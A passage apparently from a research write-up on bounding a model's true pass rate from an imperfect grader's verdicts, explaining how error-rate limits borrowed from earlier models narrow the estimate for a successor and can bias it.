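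These experiments took the labelled and unlabelled outputs from the same model, so they don't test reuse. But the method allows outside limits on the grader's error rates, and a lab could base these on the rates measured on earlier models. With no labels on the successor, the first four terms disappear, and every combination of values that gives the observed judged rate fits equally well. In the example above, the method could then only narrow the true pass rate to between 0.80 and 0.857. Labels on the successor would help locate the rate within that range, but if the borrowed limits exclude the grader's real error rates, the estimate will be biased however many verdicts the lab collects.
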